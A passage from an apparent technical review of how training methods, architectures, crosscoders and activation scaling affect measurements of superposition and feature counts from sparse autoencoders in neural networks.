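To create superposition, Chen and colleagues compressed the features into fewer dimensions with a fixed random matrix. The network learned in this smaller space, and a ReLU with trainable biases reduced interference at the output. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t for every a and b they tried. They attribute this to the compression mixing rare features with common ones, so that the network learns them in parallel rather than in order of frequency.

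The exponent near 1 was found experimentally and has not been derived, and it appeared only with the ReLU and biases. The uncompressed networks had neither, so they differed from the compressed networks in more than the amount of superposition. The compression matrix stayed fixed, so the experiment cannot show how superposition develops during training.

It does bear on what counts as equal training for networks of different widths. Chen and colleagues describe the loss at bottleneck width K as approximately

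L = c₁ t^(−α) + c₂ K^(−β) + L₀

More training reduces the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more width. If c₁ changes little with width, a wide and a narrow network trained for the same number of steps are about equally far above their final losses. The wide network's final loss is lower, so this gap is a larger proportion of it, and the network needs more steps before its width becomes the main limit.

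### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Bereska and colleagues tested its effect on small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons. The input contained 12 bits in three groups of four, plus a signal that selected one group. The network had to decide whether the number of ones in that group was odd or even.

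F declined steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 90%, even though Marshall and Kirchner (2024) had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues suggest redundancy as the explanation. A feature that occupies several neurons can survive the loss of one, but it also uses more of the layer's capacity, so the network keeps fewer features. If each feature needed four neurons to itself, for instance, a layer with 64 neurons could hold only 16 features. Wider networks were less sensitive to dropout, as expected if capacity was the constraint.

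Neuron test results can therefore rise while dictionary counts fall, or the reverse. A feature spread over four neurons still has one direction, so spreading it can increase the number of polysemantic neurons without increasing F.

The experiment did not measure redundancy, though, and accuracy fell along with F. F may have fallen partly because networks with heavy dropout learned less of the task. Comparing networks with different dropout rates but equal accuracy would help separate these explanations.

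### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes, because disturbing one feature also disturbs others with overlapping directions. If so, training a network on adversarial examples should reduce superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested this on images of digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They varied the strength of the adversarial changes, the number of classes and the width of the network. In each case they compared F with its value in the same architecture after ordinary training. All SAEs had four latents per dimension and the same sparsity weight.

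Adversarial training raised F in some networks and lowered it in others. The width sweeps gave these results:

| Network and data | Range of widths | Effect on F in the narrowest network | Effect on F in the widest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hidden-layer MLP, MNIST | 8 to 512 neurons | Decrease | Increase, even with ten classes |
| One-layer convolutional network, MNIST | 8 to 64 filters | Decrease | Increase, even with ten classes |
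| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ¼ to 2 times a base width | Almost none overall | Large increase |

Adversarial training was more likely to lower F on harder tasks. In networks with several layers, F rose to as much as twice its baseline with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two ten-class datasets, produced larger decreases than MNIST. With three classes, weak adversarial training raised F and stronger training lowered it again.

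In ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, F fell by up to 50% in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in late ones. The late increase disappeared in the quarter-width version. To get one figure per network, the researchers weighted each layer by its number of parameters, so the late layers, which contain most of the parameters, dominate that figure. The relationship with width was close to linear in the logarithm of width (R² = 0.93), but it is based on only four widths.

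Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that defend against attacks, while networks without it keep only the most useful ones. They did not identify any defensive features, and they list several patterns that this does not explain, such as two-class networks sometimes having fewer features than three-class ones.

Each result in these sweeps is relative to the baseline for its width, so the sweeps show how width changes the effect of adversarial training, not whether wide networks have more features than narrow ones. They also do not settle whether superposition causes vulnerability, a proposal for which Shi and colleagues cite Gorton and Lewis (2025) and Elhage and colleagues. The proposed cause is interference, which depends on the angles between feature directions, which F does not measure. A network could add features while reducing the overlaps that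 an attacker exploits, so studies that use F and studies that measure overlap could reach different conclusions about the same networks.

### Preference tuning

After pretraining, developers usually tune language models to give responses that people prefer. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Using two indirect measures, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* that DPO makes models more monosemantic.

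Yan and colleagues measured three GPT-2 models with the weight statistic of Gurnee and colleagues, which multiplies the length of a neuron's input weight vector by its bias. DPO shifted the statistic towards monosemanticity in the earlier layers and away from it in the later ones. Because most weights barely changed, they calculated the shift from 100 selected dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about the average neuron.

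Llama 2 has no bias terms, so the researchers measured how much the 7-billion-parameter version's MLP activations differed between texts. The difference rose quickly during DPO and then fell, and they attribute the fall to overfitting. The result of the comparison depends on when tuning stops.

Dissimilarity between the activations for different texts is also a poor measure of monosemanticity. If every activation vector contained the same constant component, shrinking that component would make the vectors for different texts less similar without making any neuron more specific or changing the number of features. The study is evidence that DPO changes MLP activations, but only weak evidence that it reduces superposition.

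### Matching the training of different widths

Dropout alone could halve F in a network of fixed width, which would change ψ as much as doubling the width with F constant. A researcher comparing two widths can therefore mistake an effect of training for an effect of width if the networks also differ in regularisation. Weight decay poses the same risk, since it determined whether the toy models of Liu and colleagues dropped features or represented them all.

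The amount of training also affects these comparisons. If a wide and a narrow network are trained on modular addition for the same number of steps, and only the wide one has passed the grokking transition, the wide network may have the lower F because it has reached a later stage. The difference could disappear once the narrow network passes the transition too. The same problem arises with language models, because developers often train larger models on more text. Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how much training they have had. The last OLMo-1B checkpoint that Bayazit and colleagues used had been trained on about ten times as many tokens as their last Pythia-1B checkpoint.

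Yan and colleagues found no consistent relation between the weight statistic and model size. GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters appeared more monosemantic than the one with 355 million, but GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, appeared less monosemantic than all three. Yan and colleagues warn that differences in training data and methods make such comparisons unreliable. But differences in data cannot explain every irregularity, since they also cite Gurnee and colleagues' results for the Pythia models, which all had the same training data. Pythia-410M appeared more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B appeared less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B.

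Pythia is the most suitable public suite for separating width from training data. A given step corresponds to the same text in every model, and the checkpoints allow comparisons before the end of training. Xu and colleagues list the intermediate checkpoints that several developers have released:

| Model suite | Sizes | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 |
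| Stanford's GPT-2 models | 124 and 355 million | 609 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | about 1,454 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 and 13 billion | about 964 |
| Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 405 billion | none |

Suites with only two model sizes can show a difference between them but not a trend. For families without intermediate checkpoints, researchers can compare only the finished models, which may be at different stages of training. Checkpoints from a single run share a tokenizer, data mixture and objective, so differences in these don't affect the comparison. They also share a width, so comparing them can't show how width affects superposition.

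Even in Pythia, after the same number of tokens, a larger model usually has a lower loss but may still be further from the best loss it could reach. Researchers could therefore measure F at checkpoints with equal tokens and again at checkpoints with equal loss, where the larger model will usually have seen less text. If ψ changes with width in the same direction in both comparisons, the amount of training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Pythia checkpoints make both comparisons possible if researchers fit a new dictionary to each one.

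## Differences between architectures

Networks with the same width and training can differ in superposition because of their design. An activation function can weaken features that are spread across several neurons. Sparse routing can separate features by sending the inputs that contain them to different parts of a layer. Pooling merges the vectors from many positions into one, and recurrence carries earlier inputs forward in a state of fixed size, so either could force more features into the same number of dimensions. Most measurements of these effects come from small networks, and few studies use the same measure.

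### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in a transformer's MLPs to make its neurons easier to interpret. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each value by its softmax over the hidden layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones, so the vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature also shrinks less if it lies on one neuron than if it is spread across several. In a layer of eight neurons, a feature of length 4 keeps a length of about 3.5 on a single neuron, but only about 0.9 if four neurons share it equally.

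In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

With SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as a model 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, restored the lost performance. In the eight-neuron example, LayerNorm gives both vectors the same length again. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that part of the superposition returns through small activations that LayerNorm enlarges.

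The share of interpretable neurons is not enough to tell whether SoLU reduced superposition, because aligning features with neurons would also raise that share. The loss of performance is more informative, because rotating features onto neurons should barely reduce performance if ordinary models had no more features than neurons. The team regards its results as moderate evidence for superposition, but it had originally added LayerNorm to fix possible problems with activation scale and optimisation, and fixing those would also restore performance.

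LayerNorm also cancels the softmax denominator, which is the same for every neuron on a given token, so the network computes exactly what it would with the activation function x · exp(x). But the people judging the neurons saw activations from before LayerNorm had cancelled the denominator. The denominator shrinks a neuron's activation on tokens that strongly activate other neurons, so the neuron's highest activations come from tokens on which it dominates. If the judges relied on a neuron's strongest examples, some of the gain could come from this change in the examples. Repeating the test on x · exp(x) would show how much.

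SoLU probably did align some features with neurons. The results do not show that SoLU models represent fewer features.

### Routing to experts

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. In a dense model, each layer has one MLP that processes every token. Routing can reduce interference because features in different experts cannot interfere with each other unless both experts are active.

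Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy models that compress and reconstruct 100 features. Their dense model had 20 dimensions. The MoE models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, of which 1, 2 or 5 were active on each input. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the value fell as the number of experts rose. The score for an MoE model with k active experts of m dimensions each is

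score = (1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖² / m, summed over experts

Here ‖Wₑ‖² is the total squared length of the feature vectors in expert e. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that expert e is active and as its average routing weight, but the probabilities add up to k and the weights add up to 1. If every expert had two features per dimension, the score would be 2 in all three MoE models using probabilities, but 2, 1 and 0.4 using weights. The fall with the number of experts could therefore come partly from the formula. The difference between the dense model and the four-expert model could not come from the formula, because both definitions agree when k is 1.

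The dense model had the lowest reconstruction error at every level of feature sparsity, even though the MoE models had less superposition. The gap narrowed with more experts. The dense model used all 20 dimensions on every input, while the MoE models used four or five, so a comparison with equal active dimensions might give a different result.

Routing did not remove superposition either. In another experiment, each network had 10 experts with 10 dimensions each. Of 1,000 experts from 100 ordinary training runs, 461 represented no features without overlap, and only one represented as many as four without overlap. In principle, an MoE model could avoid superposition by having a separate expert for every possible combination of active features. For 100 features with at most five active at once, that would require about 75 million experts.

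The best evidence from language models comes from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which applied sparse probes like those of Gurnee and colleagues to 58 properties in 12 models. In MoE models, a probe on one neuron often scored nearly as well as a probe on many, while in dense models the one-neuron probe did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, so total size is unlikely to explain the difference. Scores were also higher in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 25%.

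However, the design favours MoE models. For each property, Herbst and colleagues kept the best layer of a dense model but the best expert in any layer of an MoE model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 MoE layers with many experts each, so there are far more candidates than in a dense model. Models with sparser routing also tend to have more experts, which could partly explain the trend with sparsity.

They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. This is partly justified, because tokens that never reach an expert cannot cause interference there, but it can change the share of positive examples. The original samples were half positive, so a probe that always predicts positive would have an F1 score of 0.67. On a sample that is 90% positive, the same probe would score 0.95. Unless the researchers rebalanced the samples after filtering, a high score could reflect which tokens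 the router sent more than how the neuron responded to them. Reporting the score of an always-positive probe for each expert would show whether this happened.

Other work finds that whole experts are polysemantic. *RouterInterp*, a 2026 paper on how routers assign tokens, argues that each expert serves unrelated domains. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) also finds experts that activate for unrelated concepts, but reports that the sequence of experts a token passes through across layers is more specific. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed different paths in Python type annotations, before lists or explanations, and in times of day. Herbst and colleagues, by contrast, describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

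These disagreements concern experts, so they do not directly contradict the results for neurons. An expert would still be polysemantic if one of its neurons responded only to patent law and another only to chemical suffixes.

### Graph networks and pooling

Graph networks process data made up of nodes and links, such as atoms and bonds. Each layer updates a node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, much as a convolutional network updates the vector at each image position using nearby positions. A pooling step then combines all the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph.

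*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) compares three kinds of graph network. A GCN takes a weighted sum of the neighbours' vectors with fixed weights, a GIN adds the vectors and applies an MLP, and a GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. In one task, the input was a chain of 20 nodes, most of them belonging to one of 16 types. The network had to report which types occurred on two adjacent nodes.

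The researchers estimated a direction for each concept, using probes for the node vectors and class averages for the graph vectors. They then scored the overlap between directions as

(mean squared overlap − lowest possible value) / (value for random directions − lowest possible value)

A score of 0 is the best possible arrangement, and 1 is no better than chance. The reference values depend on the number of dimensions the directions effectively occupy, so the score, unlike the mean squared overlap of token vectors, does not automatically fall as width increases.

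As the final hidden layer widened, the overlap score fell, rose again when the width was close to 16, and fell once more. The suggested explanation is that extra width gives existing directions more room but also lets the network form new ones. Near 16 dimensions, the network uses the extra width mainly for new features, and overlap rises until the network has learned them all. In wide networks, the graph vectors came close to the best possible arrangement, while the node vectors often remained near the random level or worse, so the choice of measurement site can matter as much as the choice of architecture.

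In the other task, the networks had to detect whether a graph contained both a triangle and a hexagon, or both a square and a pentagon. The hidden layers had 16 dimensions, enough to give all four shapes perpendicular directions. The table shows how often at least one pair of shapes had almost the same or opposite directions (an absolute cosine above 0.9). Mean pooling averages each coordinate over the nodes, while max pooling takes each coordinate's largest value across the nodes.

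| Network | Node vectors, mean pooling | Node vectors, max pooling | Graph vectors, mean pooling | Graph vectors, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |

Pertl and colleagues conclude that max pooling makes node features share directions less in all three networks. They trained each architecture with 250 random seeds. If each percentage comes from about that many runs, only the decrease in the GCN's node vectors is clearly larger than chance variation. Max pooling increased sharing in the GIN's graph vectors.

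The differences between the three networks are much larger. Pertl and colleagues attribute the GCN's high figures to its fixed averaging, which smooths out differences between neighbouring nodes. But four features in 16 dimensions are not superposition in the sense of more features than dimensions. They use "superposition" for any sharing of directions, and here the sharing comes from how the networks compute the features. Detectors for cycles of similar length rely on many of the same paths through the graph.

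Max pooling also acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the vectors a privileged basis. When the researchers moved gradually from mean pooling towards max pooling, feature directions generally became more aligned with the axes, as probably also happened with SoLU.

An activation function can also reduce the number of usable dimensions. In some runs, the final ReLU set whole coordinates to zero on every graph, leaving fewer dimensions than classes even though the layer was nominally wide enough. LeakyReLU, which lets small negative values through, made this much less common. Dividing a feature count by the nominal width would understate the crowding in a network that has lost coordinates this way.

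In ordinary convolutional networks, the same filters apply at every position, so the channels at one position must be able to represent anything that can appear there. The natural width is therefore the number of channels, not channels times positions. Bereska and colleagues ran adversarial training experiments on both convolutional networks and MLPs, but they only made comparisons within each architecture, so their results don't show how the two architectures compare.

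### Recurrence and depth

A transformer can use attention to look up vectors from earlier tokens. A recurrent model has only its current state, which must contain everything from earlier tokens that it will need later. If a task requires the model to store one of 10 possible symbols from each of the last five steps, the state has to distinguish 50 combinations of symbol and delay. This favors superposition in the recurrent state, so a dictionary fitted to the residual stream of a recurrent model such as Mamba could miss it.

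The nearly equal polysemanticity scores across the layers of the six-layer Mamba model mentioned earlier do not test this idea. A test would require a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, and measurements at sites that play a similar role in both models.

*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) measured feature dimensionality in each layer of a plain feed-forward network with four layers and a width of 2,000. The paper used the formula that Ge and colleagues applied to pretraining checkpoints, with vectors taken from each layer's weights. The network was trained on functions with a known structure, using either correct or randomly shuffled labels.

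The paper's text and a graph caption give conflicting accounts of the result. According to the text, the first layer of the network trained on 20,000 correctly labeled examples had a few features with substantial dimensionality and many near zero. This pattern disappeared in deeper layers and never appeared with shuffled labels. The graph's caption attributes the sparse pattern to shuffled labels and a more diffuse one to correct labels.

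Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret. A feature's dimensionality can be near zero either because the network has not learned it or because many other features share its direction. Göring and colleagues also found that changing the scale of the network's output during training could strongly alter the distribution. This makes their experiment poor evidence for any trend in superposition with depth.

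The architecture studies measured different things:

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers measured | What else could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | SoLU and ordinary transformers | Share of neurons that people can explain | Alignment with neurons |
| Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) | Toy MoE and dense models | Squared length of feature vectors per dimension | Definition of the routing term, active dimensions |
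| Herbst and colleagues | MoE and dense language models | F1 score of probes on a few neurons | Number of experts, share of positive examples |
| Pertl and colleagues | Three graph networks | Overlap of directions for chosen concepts | Choice of concepts, node or graph vectors |
| Göring and colleagues | Layers of one feed-forward network | Dimensionality of weight vectors | Unlearned features, output scale |

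The rows cannot be ranked because there is no way to convert between these measures. For example, a rotation can change the share of neurons that people can explain without changing the overlap between directions. Splitting a dense layer into experts could lower the number of features per dimension without making any neuron easier to explain.

### One dictionary for two models

Fitting a single dictionary to two models avoids having to compare counts from separate dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues proposed crosscoders for this purpose as well as for comparing layers. Both models process the same text, and each latent has one activation per token but a separate vector for each model. If these vectors have lengths a and b in models A and B, the latent's relative length is

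a / (a + b)

Latents with a value near 0.5 count as shared, those near 1 as exclusive to model A, and those near 0 as exclusive to model B.

This classification depends on the sparsity penalty. The standard penalty multiplies a latent's activation by a + b, so one shared latent is penalized as much as two exclusive ones, just as with layers. A penalty based on the combined length, √(a² + b²), would reduce the shared latent's penalty by about 30% if a and b are equal. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents do not appear with this second penalty, though they present their results as preliminary.

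They also tested the method on artificial activations with known features. In one test, both models drew on a common pool of features, and the researchers varied how often a feature was active in both models on the same input. The crosscoder learned exclusive latents for features that were rarely active in both models at once, even though both models had those features. The number of exclusive latents was similar for each model.

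A crosscoder may learn separate latents for a feature that two models share, because a shared latent has only one activation for both. Suppose the feature is active in model A but not in model B on some token. A shared latent that fires removes the error in A but adds an equally large error in B. If this happens often, two exclusive latents, one for each model, give a better reconstruction. This can affect comparisons between architectures, which may compute the same property at different times. If a recurrent model began to represent a text as French a few tokens later than a transformer did, a crosscoder might assign each model its own latent for French.

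A limited dictionary size has the opposite effect and favours shared latents, because each one reduces the error in both models. In a test with 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 true features, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that several exclusive features then have to combine in one latent to compete for space. In real language models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many seemed polysemantic. The number of exclusive latents can therefore be too high when models use the same feature on different tokens, and too low when one latent combines several features.

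There are partial remedies. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made the exclusive latents more specific by reserving some other latents for shared features, giving those latents the same vector in both models and reducing their sparsity penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* tests more directly whether a latent's concept is present in each model. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder often misclassified latents. A BatchTopK version, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of penalising the sum of activations, found more latents that were truly specific to the chat model.

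*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) combined both changes to compare an MoE model with a dense one. Both models had five layers and the same number of active parameters, and were trained on the same 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the third layer's outputs. It had 910 latents specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared by both.

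These categories are loose. The paper counts a latent as exclusive to one model if its vector in the other model is less than about 60% as long, so an "MoE-only" latent can still contribute substantially to the dense model. A difference in activation scale between the models could also move many latents across the threshold.

The modified crosscoder may be a poor fit for these models. Chaudhari and colleagues adopted it because the standard version classified many latents as shared even though their vectors in the two models were almost perpendicular. But the residual stream has no privileged basis, so separately trained models need not use the same coordinates, and a feature they share can easily have perpendicular vectors in the two. Giving shared latents the same vector in both models makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for two models trained from scratch.

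The paper concludes that the MoE model has fewer and more specialised features. However, the latents exclusive to the MoE model fired more often than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. If frequent firing indicates merged features, as in the artificial tests, the 910 latents could represent more than 910 features. The researchers did not examine what the latents respond to. A useful control would be a crosscoder for two dense models that differ only in their random seeds, since any exclusive latents could not come from a difference in architecture.

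*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) avoids the length thresholds by dividing the dictionary in advance into latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B and shared latents. An exclusive latent cannot contribute to the other model. In a test with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary was small. It also usually produced more false positives, which Jiralerspong and Bricken accept because they want to find unexpected behaviour in new models, and missing a difference would be worse than checking a false one.

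A further drawback of the design for measuring superposition is that the researcher decides how many latents are exclusive, for instance 5% in the comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, so their number does not measure how much the models differ. The exclusive latents included one for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Both models are dense transformers, and these differences probably come from their training data rather than their architecture.

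## Activation scale and tokenizers

Two layers can represent the same features with activations of very different sizes, and two language models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Both differences can change the counts that researchers get from a dictionary, even when superposition is the same.

### Units in the SAE's loss

Suppose a researcher multiplies every activation vector by c. If the weights of an SAE with an activation penalty stay the same and its biases also grow by a factor of c, so do its latents and its reconstructions. Its loss, ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, becomes

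c²‖x − x′‖² + cλ Σ zᵢ = c² (‖x − x′‖² + (λ/c) Σ zᵢ)

The factor c² does not affect which weights are best, so the best SAE for the enlarged activations is the best one for the original activations with λ/c in place of λ. For example, doubling the activations has the same effect as halving λ.

For example, suppose a layer has three features with perpendicular directions and strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0.3. They occur independently and equally often, and each has its own latent. When a feature of strength s is present, the best value for its latent minimises (s − z)² + λz, which gives z = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.5, every latent is 0.25 below the strength of its feature:

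| Activations multiplied by | Feature strengths | Latents | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 5, 2, 1.5 | 4.75, 1.75, 1.25 | 2.54 |

The representation is the same in all three rows, and F would be 2.61 without a penalty. The formula for F does not depend on units, because scaling all latents by the same factor leaves their shares unchanged, but the units do matter when the researcher trains the SAE.

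The effect can be large in practice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results, gives the L0 of dictionaries with 131,072 latents, trained on small transformers with different sparsity weights:

| Site | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one-layer model | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| MLP, four-layer model | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

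By the derivation above, doubling the residual stream's activations at λ = 10 would raise L0 from 8.7 to 33.2. This assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss, which it may not. Anthropic also warns that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

Bereska and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in their experiments on dropout and adversarial training and do not mention rescaling the activations. If adversarial training made a layer's activations larger, F could rise without any new features. Repeating the measurements on rescaled activations would show whether this accounts for part of the changes they found.

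### Width and the sparsity weight

The effect of a given λ can also depend on layer width. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) averaged the squared error over a layer's n coordinates but summed the penalty over the latents. Multiplying their loss by n gives ‖x − x′‖² + nλ Σ zᵢ. The same λ therefore penalises activity eight times as heavily in a layer with 4,096 dimensions as in one with 512, if the activations have the same length.

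Anthropic later summed the error instead and multiplied each dataset by a constant that made the average vector length √n, so that λ would mean the same thing in transformers of different sizes. An example configuration from Decode Research, which documents software for training SAEs, also scales by average length and uses Anthropic's default of λ = 5.

However, this scaling treats different widths equally only if the number of active features grows in proportion to width, which may not hold. If k perpendicular features of equal strength s are active on a token, the vector's length is s√k. The scaling sets this length to √n, so s = √(n/k). With 64 active features, s is 2.8 in 512 dimensions and 8 in 4,096. At λ = 5, the penalty subtracts 2.5 from each latent, which leaves 12% of the strength in the narrow layer and 69% in the wide one. If the wide layer had 512 active features instead, s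 would be 2.8 in both.

### Residual stream growth and outliers

Residual stream activations tend to grow with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that vector length grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. If λ were the same at every layer, the sparsity penalty would be about eight times weaker at the end of the network than at the start, and F would tend to rise with depth.

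The post attributes this growth to LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before attention and the MLP read it. A later layer cannot easily cancel a feature that is already in the stream, but it can make the feature relatively weaker by adding larger ones. Many recent models use RMSNorm instead, which computes

RMSNorm(x) = √n (x/‖x‖) ⊙ g

where ⊙ multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain from g. Attention and the MLP thus receive the vector's direction but not its length. To test how much length matters, Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, exchanged either the directions or the lengths of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens. Exchanging directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much.

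A few activations can be far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four such outliers among the roughly 40,000 activations in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest reached 7,000, while the median size was about 0.3.

These outliers often occur on the first token. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), tokens in Qwen3-4B have activations of comparable size until one layer, where the first token's activations suddenly grow. The residual stream then carries the large values forward. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the outliers to the first layer's MLP in all the models it studied and finds that the final layers generate new ones. The layers on either side of such a jump can differ greatly in average activation scale even if they represent ordinary tokens similarly.

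Changing the architecture does not necessarily prevent massive activations. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 million and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answers. The outlier on the first token reappeared in that channel, and training the channel to be sparse made the outlier larger.

Outliers can also distort the rescaling that is meant to make layers comparable. Suppose the first token of every passage has a vector of length 7,000 and all other tokens have length 30. A researcher could divide by the average length, as Anthropic did up to a factor of √n, or by the root mean square (RMS) length, as in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026). The RMS gives large values more weight:

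| Passage length | Average length | RMS length | Ordinary token divided by average | Ordinary token divided by RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 57 | 439 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 tokens | 37 | 221 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

With passages of 256 tokens, the same λ would penalise ordinary tokens almost eight times as heavily after RMS scaling as after scaling by the average. Leaving out the first token would make all four scaled values equal to 1, but it would not remove outliers at other positions.

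### Remedies and what they discard

Researchers can rescale the activations in several ways or use a dictionary with a fixed L0.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Real information it may discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing each layer by one number | Differences in average scale | Differences between tokens and between coordinates | Absolute strength of features that persist across layers |
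| Scaling each token's vector to length 1 | Differences in length between tokens | Coordinates that dominate a vector | Overall strength of a token's features |
| Centring on the average vector | Any component shared by all tokens | Differences in scale | Features present on every token |
| Whitening | Differences in variance between directions | Rare extreme values | Relative strengths of features and angles between them |
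| Fixing L0 | Effect of a layer's average scale | Differences between tokens | Differences in the number of active features |

Dividing activations by one number per layer is the mildest form of rescaling. *ReSAE* (2026) does this because the residual stream's norm changes with depth. But if layer 0 writes a feature with strength 1 and the stream then grows eightfold, the feature's strength in the last layer is only 1/8 after rescaling. With λ = 0.5, its latent would be zero there, although the feature is still in the stream. Whether to count features in the rescaled or the original activations depends on the question. A component that normalises its input also receives the feature at an eighth of its original relative strength.

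*FineScope* (2025) rescales the reconstruction error instead of the activations. It divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, partly to make the sparsity weight more transferable between layers. With an ordinary activation penalty, the penalty also needs to be rescaled. Otherwise, multiplying the activations by c would leave the error term unchanged but multiply the penalty by c, so larger activations would now produce sparser dictionaries, reversing the original problem.

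Scaling every token's vector to length 1, as Gao and colleagues did, gives all tokens equal influence. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does the same after subtracting the average of each vector's coordinates. With either method, a feature's measured strength depends on what else is active. A feature of strength 1 keeps that strength if it occurs alone, but drops to 0.32 if a perpendicular feature of strength 3 is also present. At λ = 0.5, its latent drops from 0.75 to 0.07. Weak features are therefore most likely to disappear from the count on tokens with many active features.

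Centring matters because a component shared by all tokens can dominate F. Suppose each feature in the three-feature example is present on 10% of tokens, and every token also contains a constant vector of length 3 in another perpendicular direction. A latent with the value 2.75 would then be active on every token and account for 97% of the total activation. F would fall from 1.88 to 1.18, even though the dictionary has one more active latent. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by subtracting a learned vector from the activations before encoding them. Bereska and colleagues left this step out of their SAEs for simplicity.

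Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. In the three-feature example, it would make the features equally strong, so F would be 3 at any λ small enough to keep the latents active. This could help if feature strengths are arbitrary, but it could also amplify directions that contain only noise.

A simpler relative of whitening subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method, which can change the angles between features. For example, if the first of two coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 and an outlier raises the second's to 10, the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their squared overlap rises from 0 to 0.96. Researchers should therefore measure overlap on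 the original activations or convert the directions back to the original scale first.

### Long vectors in dictionaries with a fixed L0

A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity weight, so multiplying all activations by c multiplies its entire loss by c². The same latents therefore stay active, and F does not change. But differences in activation norm between tokens can still affect which latents the dictionary learns.

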